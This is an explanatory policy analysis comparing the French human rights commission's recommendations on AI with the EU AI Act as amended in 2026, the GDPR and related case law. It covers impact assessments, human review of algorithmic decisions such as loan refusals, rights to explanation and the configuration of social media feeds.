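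Some of these checks need sensitive data, because a deployer cannot test whether a score disadvantages a religious or ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, allows deployers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards. However, the new Article 4a expressly creates no duty to look for bias, and that duty was the CNCDH's concern.

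### Training, public debate and schools (Recommendations 12 to 14)

People can only take part in these checks if they know something about AI. The CNCDH therefore asked for public investment in training and information for everyone, such as free online courses. It wanted national consultations modelled on France's bioethics forum, the États généraux de la bioéthique, that made a particular effort to include the poorest people. It also asked the Ministry of Education to teach pupils about the technical, political and social issues that AI raises, and to give teachers materials.

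### What the AI Act requires of deployers

Article 27 of the AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, but from fewer organisations than the CNCDH wanted.

| | The opinion | AI Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Every deployer | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers using AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance |
| Which systems | All AI systems | High-risk systems in listed areas, except critical infrastructure |
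| Must the deployer justify using AI? | Yes, as necessary, suitable and proportionate | No |
| Consultation before use | Yes, where risks are high | The preamble suggests it where appropriate; employers must inform workers and their representatives |
| Checks during use | With staff and affected people where risks are significant | By the deployer, following the provider's instructions |

The Act classes AI used in recruitment as high-risk, but Article 27 does not require a private company that uses AI to select job applicants to assess its effect on their rights. This is the largest gap between the Act and Recommendation 9.

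Article 27 requires the deployer to describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups it will affect, and what harm they might suffer. The deployer must also describe human oversight and say what it will do if the harm occurs. The family benefits fund could meet all these requirements without explaining why it needs a score instead of random checks.

The Act probably covers the fund's algorithm, since its high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. The fund could argue that its score only selects files and that inspectors decide what to reclaim. The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027, but public authorities have until August 2030 for systems already in service, unless they change the design significantly before then.

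Article 26 also requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must monitor the system, suspend its use if they find a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, override their results and stop them. The CNCDH wanted human oversight of these systems to be carried out by a group that includes the people concerned. The Act requires more than one person only for verifying matches made by remote biometric identification.

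Article 4 on AI literacy used to require providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. The amended article requires them to take measures to "support the development" of that knowledge, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level. The European Commission and member states have to help them, for example with training. This public support resembles what Recommendation 12 called for, but the duty on employers is now weaker.

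### Cost, duplication and self-assessment

The first argument for a narrower duty is that a broad one creates too much work. The CNCDH's proposal applied to every AI system, so a company would have to consider the rights at stake even in a spam filter. Recommendation 9 reduces the work by asking for a detailed evaluation of risks only when the deployer has found some, but an office that uses a chatbot for dozens of tasks would still have a lot of paperwork. It seems reasonable to exempt trivial uses for this reason, but much harder to justify exempting private employers that use high-risk systems, since a rejected applicant can lose a great deal.

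Recommendation 9 also overlaps with the GDPR, which already requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk processing of personal data, including an assessment of necessity and proportionality. For the family benefits fund, much of the recommendation would therefore repeat an existing duty. The CNCDH knew about the GDPR assessment but wanted one that also covered other rights and systems that use no personal data. The 2026 amendments address this overlap by letting deployers refer to their data protection assessment or copy parts of it, and the European Commission's AI Office has to provide a questionnaire that makes this easier.

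The most serious problem with the assessment is that the organisation that wants to use a system also judges whether it should. The CNCDH answered that the assessment makes the organisation responsible for its choice and gives other people something to discuss. The EU AI Act also requires deployers to send their results to a market surveillance authority, a regulator that enforces the Act, and requires public authorities to register a summary in an EU database. The regulator does not have to approve the assessment before the deployer starts using the system.

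Early evidence suggests that organisations will struggle with the assessment even when they mean well. In December 2025, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reported on interviews with providers and deployers of high-risk systems, many of whom were familiar with data protection but had little idea how to assess risks to other rights. The family benefits fund is better prepared than most, with a charter on algorithms, an ethics committee and an internal study of discrimination, but it took a lawsuit to bring that study before a judge.

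### Independent supervision

None of the 19 recommendations creates or names a supervisory authority. The opinion mentions a regulator in paragraph 11, but only as the supervisor of voluntary labels and certificates. Under the proposal discussed in paragraphs 53 and 54, either approved private bodies or the providers themselves would check how providers monitor their systems. The CNCDH calls this approach necessary but insufficient where the risks are significant. Its remedy was to involve staff and affected people, but the main weakness of its scheme is that they have no power to order a company to do anything.

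The CNCDH addressed this subject more directly in the joint statement of November 2023. The signatories wanted further bans, a way for people harmed by AI to complain and obtain redress, and a role for human rights and equality bodies in supervision. The final Act lets anyone complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights obtain documents that the Act requires.

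The Digital Omnibus put that power in question. On 12 March 2026, Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and national human rights institutions, issued a statement on the planned amendments. The Dutch human rights institute sent it to its Senate with the College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026). The statement made five requests about the AI Act:

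| Request | Result in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Let rights bodies obtain documents directly | They must ask the market surveillance authority |
| Keep the public register of systems that providers consider exempt from the high-risk rules | Kept, with less information |
| Keep August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Allow the use of sensitive data against bias only where strictly necessary | Kept |
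| Keep a binding duty on AI literacy | Kept in a weaker form |

The networks feared that going through another authority would cause delays and let that authority filter the information. Ireland's human rights commission, IHREC, warned of "procedural gatekeeping". EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, wrote in April that the drafts seriously weakened the powers of rights bodies. After the agreement in May, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) concluded that the final text weakened the Act as a whole.

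The final text of Article 77 is less harmful than these warnings might suggest. A market surveillance authority must provide the documents without undue delay, and must request them from the provider or deployer if necessary. Rights bodies also keep any power they have under other laws to demand information directly, so the change will matter most in countries where those powers are weak.

In France, the bodies with Article 77 powers include the CNIL and the Defender of Rights. In September 2025, the government published a plan, which required legislation, to divide market surveillance among several authorities. The consumer protection directorate, the DGCCRF, would coordinate them. The CNIL would supervise biometric systems, among others, and the banking and insurance regulator would supervise credit scoring.

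The Defender of Rights can already demand documents from the organisations it investigates and submit observations to courts. It has submitted observations in the case against the family benefits fund, well before the AI Act's duties for systems like the fund's apply.

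## Rights of people subject to algorithmic decisions

The CNCDH's last five recommendations concern decisions about individuals and the online services they use. Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a loan, and the bank's software compares her with past borrowers and recommends refusing her. The CNCDH recommends that a trained employee check this result (Recommendation 15). The bank would also have to tell her that it had used an algorithm (17) and let her ask a human to review her file (18). Public bodies would have to explain such decisions intelligibly, and France would consider extending that duty to private organisations such as banks (19).

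### The law in 2022

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the GDPR's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

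The CNCDH criticised the GDPR for covering only personal data, and its Article 22 for having too many exceptions. A bank, for example, can argue that it needs automated loan decisions to handle its contracts. A bigger problem may be that Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an employee confirms whatever the software recommends, the bank can say that a person made the decision.

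French law was stricter with public bodies. Under the Code of Relations between the Public and the Administration, a public body that uses an algorithm to make an individual decision must say so. If the person asks, it must also communicate, in an intelligible form:

- how far and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision
- which data it processed and where they came from
- the settings and, where applicable, their weights, as applied to the person's situation
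- the operations the algorithm carried out

The code's many exceptions protect government deliberations, national defence, foreign policy, public security, the currency, court proceedings and the detection of offences, among other things.

The Constitutional Council set further limits in June 2018, when it reviewed a law allowing some administrative decisions to be fully automatic. A public body may not base a decision solely on an algorithm whose workings it must keep secret. It also may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the body's control, because officials must be able to explain in detail how the algorithm handled a person's case. In its discussion of human intervention, the CNCDH cites the rule on secrecy but not the one on self-revising algorithms, which is more relevant to machine learning.

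### The employee who checks the result (Recommendation 15)

The CNCDH wanted human intervention for all algorithmic processing that affects people's rights, with stricter arrangements where the risk is higher. Its main worry was automation bias, the tendency to defer to a system's output. For example, a bank employee with dozens of files to review may see a low score next to a loan applicant's name. Accepting the score is quick and easy to defend, but if the employee overrides it and the applicant fails to repay, colleagues may ask why. The employee can therefore end up signing every refusal without really checking any of them.

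The CNCDH said employees should know how the system works, including the data behind it, the weight of each criterion and how reliable it is. It also called for training that focuses on the system's limits, such as biased data and results that are only probabilities, and said employees should not face extra formalities when they depart from the system's recommendation.

The CNCDH asks for information and training for the *intervenant*, the person who steps in to check the result. The English translation uses "stakeholder", which readers could take to mean the borrower or a consumer association.

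The CNCDH also noted that this person sometimes needs data the system did not process. This may be the most useful idea in the passage, although Recommendation 15 leaves it out. An employee who sees only an applicant's score and the figures behind it has little reason to disagree with the score, but learning that the applicant has just signed a permanent job contract would provide one.

The CNCDH also recommends that people always be able to reach a human agent (Recommendation 15), but only in public services, so this would not help the bank's customers.

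### Whether human checks correct errors

The experiment closest to the loan example comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 members of the public add up numbers and play a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers used the results to train "fair" models, which did not use gender or nationality, and "generic" models, which used both and favoured men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent.

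Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Those who decided alone favoured women. The fair model's advice removed this preference, while the generic model's advice led to discrimination against women and Italians.

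Even when the model graded an applicant two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe their behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. But the professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, and its biases still affected their choices. A human check can therefore be genuine and still let discrimination through, a possibility the CNCDH did not consider.

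The result also casts doubt on the CNCDH's first remedy. The professionals could see how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, and the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate, but they were no more sceptical of that model than of the fair one. However, the experiment did not test training, and participants had only a few euros at stake. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, they asked for guidance on when to override the software and feedback on whether their decisions were right. Banks would struggle to provide complete feedback because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

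Other studies report mixed results. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested AI assistance for people checking whether creditors in debt cases had met seven requirements. Assistance raised accuracy on all seven, for example from 78% to 87% on the date of the last payment and the time limit for suing. However, assisted reviewers tended to do slightly worse than unassisted ones on cases the AI got wrong. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

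The best evidence for human checks comes from a field experiment on real decisions about which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In *Better Together?* (2025), staff using an algorithm produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and social status than the algorithm would have alone. They also did better than staff without it. Human checks can thus improve decisions overall, but they protect less well against the errors that matter most to a wrongly refused borrower.

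The evidence also complicates the CNCDH's opposition to extra formalities. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that race helped predict when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice. This kind of bias is hard to find if nobody records the reasons for overrides. A bank could ask employees for a one-line reason whether they accept or reject the algorithm's recommendation, which would leave a record without making disagreement more work than agreement.

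Recommendation 15 has no rule on workload. The CNCDH worried that overworked judges would adopt whatever figure the software gave them, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the same problem wherever people must approve large numbers of decisions one by one. A bank could limit the number of files each employee reviews, or concentrate human review on borderline cases. HIIG, a Berlin research institute that studied consumer lending, found human judgement especially important in ambiguous cases.

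The AI Act mentions automation bias by name, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences. Providers of high-risk systems must enable human overseers to remain aware of the bias, but the Act does not prevent an employer from making it laborious to override a system's output.

### Being told about the algorithm (Recommendation 17)

The CNCDH objected that the administrative code's exceptions let public bodies hide both how an algorithm works and the fact that they used one. A public body may have good reasons to hide the workings, such as preventing people from evading a security check, but the CNCDH saw no such reason to hide the fact that an algorithm was used. People who know this fact can raise it in an appeal, even if they don't know how the algorithm works.

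This distinction is convincing for decisions that people receive anyway. Mentioning an algorithm in a letter that refuses a permit reveals little more than the refusal itself. But the CNCDH also wanted anyone merely "exposed" to an AI system to be informed, without exception. Taken literally, this would require the police to warn a suspect that software was analysing his phone records, which would defeat the purpose of the investigation.

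The CNCDH wanted the duty to inform to apply to the private sector as well. The English version of paragraph 77 extends it to "private individuals", which would exclude companies such as banks, but the French legal term *personnes privées* includes companies.

Article 50 of the AI Act covers part of this recommendation. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Deployers must disclose deepfakes and tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. These rules would not require the bank to mention the software behind its refusal.

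Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act requires deployers to inform people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them, or to help make them, in a listed area such as credit scoring. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus would set fixed dates for this requirement. It now takes effect in December 2027, along with the other duties for these systems.

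### Review by a human (Recommendation 18)

Under Recommendation 18, the woman could have a human review the refusal even if the algorithm had played only a part in it. This avoids the GDPR's problem with "solely". The CNCDH reasonably limits the right to decisions with significant consequences, since a bank could not reopen every small change to an overdraft limit. But the commission doesn't say who decides what is significant or how quickly the bank must respond, and it doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the employee who confirmed the refusal.

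Regulators and courts have since made it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal human check. In its guide *Ensuring individuals can fully exercise their rights* (2022), the CNIL asks organisations whether their decisions are fully automated "by design or in practice". It gives the example of recruitment software that ranks some CVs so low that nobody has time to look at them.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA had given a woman a poor score, and a bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning may apply to a bank that produces its own scores and has employees confirm them, but the Court did not have to decide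 that.

The data protection part of the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. A bank could then automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it, though the customer would keep the right to human intervention afterwards. The civil liberties group Liberties objects to this change, among others in the package, and cites the Dutch welfare scandal.

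The AI amendments in the EU's Digital Omnibus package moved faster than the proposed data protection changes. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) described the two parts as having diverged sharply by June. The Council of the EU (2026) was still discussing a revised data protection text in late May, and the proposed change to Article 22 of the GDPR does not appear to have become law since.

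The AI Act contains no right to human review of a decision. A market surveillance authority that receives a complaint under Article 85 can investigate the system but cannot order a bank to reconsider a loan decision.

### An intelligible explanation (Recommendation 19)

Recommendation 19 adds little to the four items that public bodies already had to communicate, except more emphasis on what a human contributed. For private organisations, the CNCDH recommends only "thinking about" the same duty. This is surprisingly cautious, given that a few paragraphs earlier the CNCDH states that people should have a guaranteed right to understand why an AI system reached its result, and names banks among the organisations that should give explanations.

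Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. In paragraph 82, the CNCDH replies that they would only have to tell the person, in simple language, what the machine took into account, including the main criteria in that person's case. They would not have to publish their source code. This is a good answer for a single explanation, because telling a borrower that her existing debts counted against her would not let a competitor copy the bank's model. A competitor that collected thousands of explanations might reconstruct part of the model, but this is a reason to limit the detail in each explanation rather than to refuse them all.

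The reply works less well for machine learning, because it depends on the bank being able to identify the main criteria. In a learned model, the effect of income may depend on age, job and payment history. Some techniques estimate how much each factor contributed to a given result, and Gaudeul and colleagues used one of them in their experiment. These estimates can misrepresent the model.

The bank could instead change one fact and run the model again. It might find that the software would have recommended the loan if the woman had earned €200 more a month. This works with any model, however complex, and gives her something she can check or act on. The explanation is incomplete, since a different change might also have led to a loan.

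In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case about the credit assessor Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the GDPR entitled her to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The ruling largely confirms what the CNCDH argued in paragraph 82 of its opinion, though only for decisions that fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

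Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to explanation to partly automated decisions. People can ask a deployer to explain a high-risk system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements if it significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers decisions by private employers and insurers as well as public bodies, so it goes beyond the CNCDH's call for reflection. Unlike the French code, it does not expressly require deployers to disclose the data sources or the weights. The right also depends on the high-risk classification, so people probably cannot use it before December 2027.

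The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, is more useful to the woman refused a loan. If the lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, she can obtain an explanation, give her point of view and ask for a review of the decision. A lender that refuses her must also tell her about the automated processing and her right to a human assessment. The directive gives her most of what Recommendations 17 to 19 propose, even when the processing is only partly automated. It generally does not cover mortgages or loans above €100,000.

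### The right to configure (Recommendation 16)

The CNCDH thought that people should be able to choose the criteria an algorithm uses when it is supposed to serve them, as in a social media feed. It had first proposed this right to configure (*droit au paramétrage*) in its *Avis sur la lutte contre la haine en ligne* (2021), as one of several tools to give users more power online. In 2022, the CNCDH based the right on freedom of conscience, and wanted people to control both which posts they see and how the platform presents them. It extended the idea to interactions with machines, such as chatbots, but did not explain which settings people should control.

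About two weeks after the CNCDH adopted the opinion, EU negotiators agreed on the Digital Services Act. Article 38 of the act requires very large platforms to offer, for each recommendation system, at least one version that does not rely on profiling. Users can choose between the versions, but the platform still designs them.

The CNCDH's *Avis pour une conception des services numériques respectueuse des droits humains* (2026), adopted on 25 June, criticises how platforms offer alternatives to personalised feeds. These alternatives are often hard to find and understand, and some platforms do not keep the user's choice for long. Platforms can then claim that people prefer the personalised feed. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice permanent for Dutch users, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom.

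The CNCDH prefers feeds based on interests that users have stated themselves, with options to see more or less of something. It does not think that showing posts in chronological order would solve the problem. It cites research in which chronological feeds increased the share of abusive or unreliable content, and notes that they reward constant posting.

The CNCDH now recommends that platforms default to an algorithm that does not use behavioural data, in addition to the right to configure. This corrects a weakness of the 2022 proposal, which relied on people to change their settings. The CNCDH also wants "algorithmic pluralism", which would let users add other companies' tools to a platform, for example to rank their feed. It asks that people be able to refuse chatbots built into platforms and uninstall them easily.

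The idea of giving users more choice began in an opinion on online hate, but it could also help someone build a feed full of hatred. The CNCDH partly addresses this by asking platforms to build moderation into their recommendation algorithms to avoid promoting violent or discriminatory posts. Users could then choose among feeds but could not turn off that limit.
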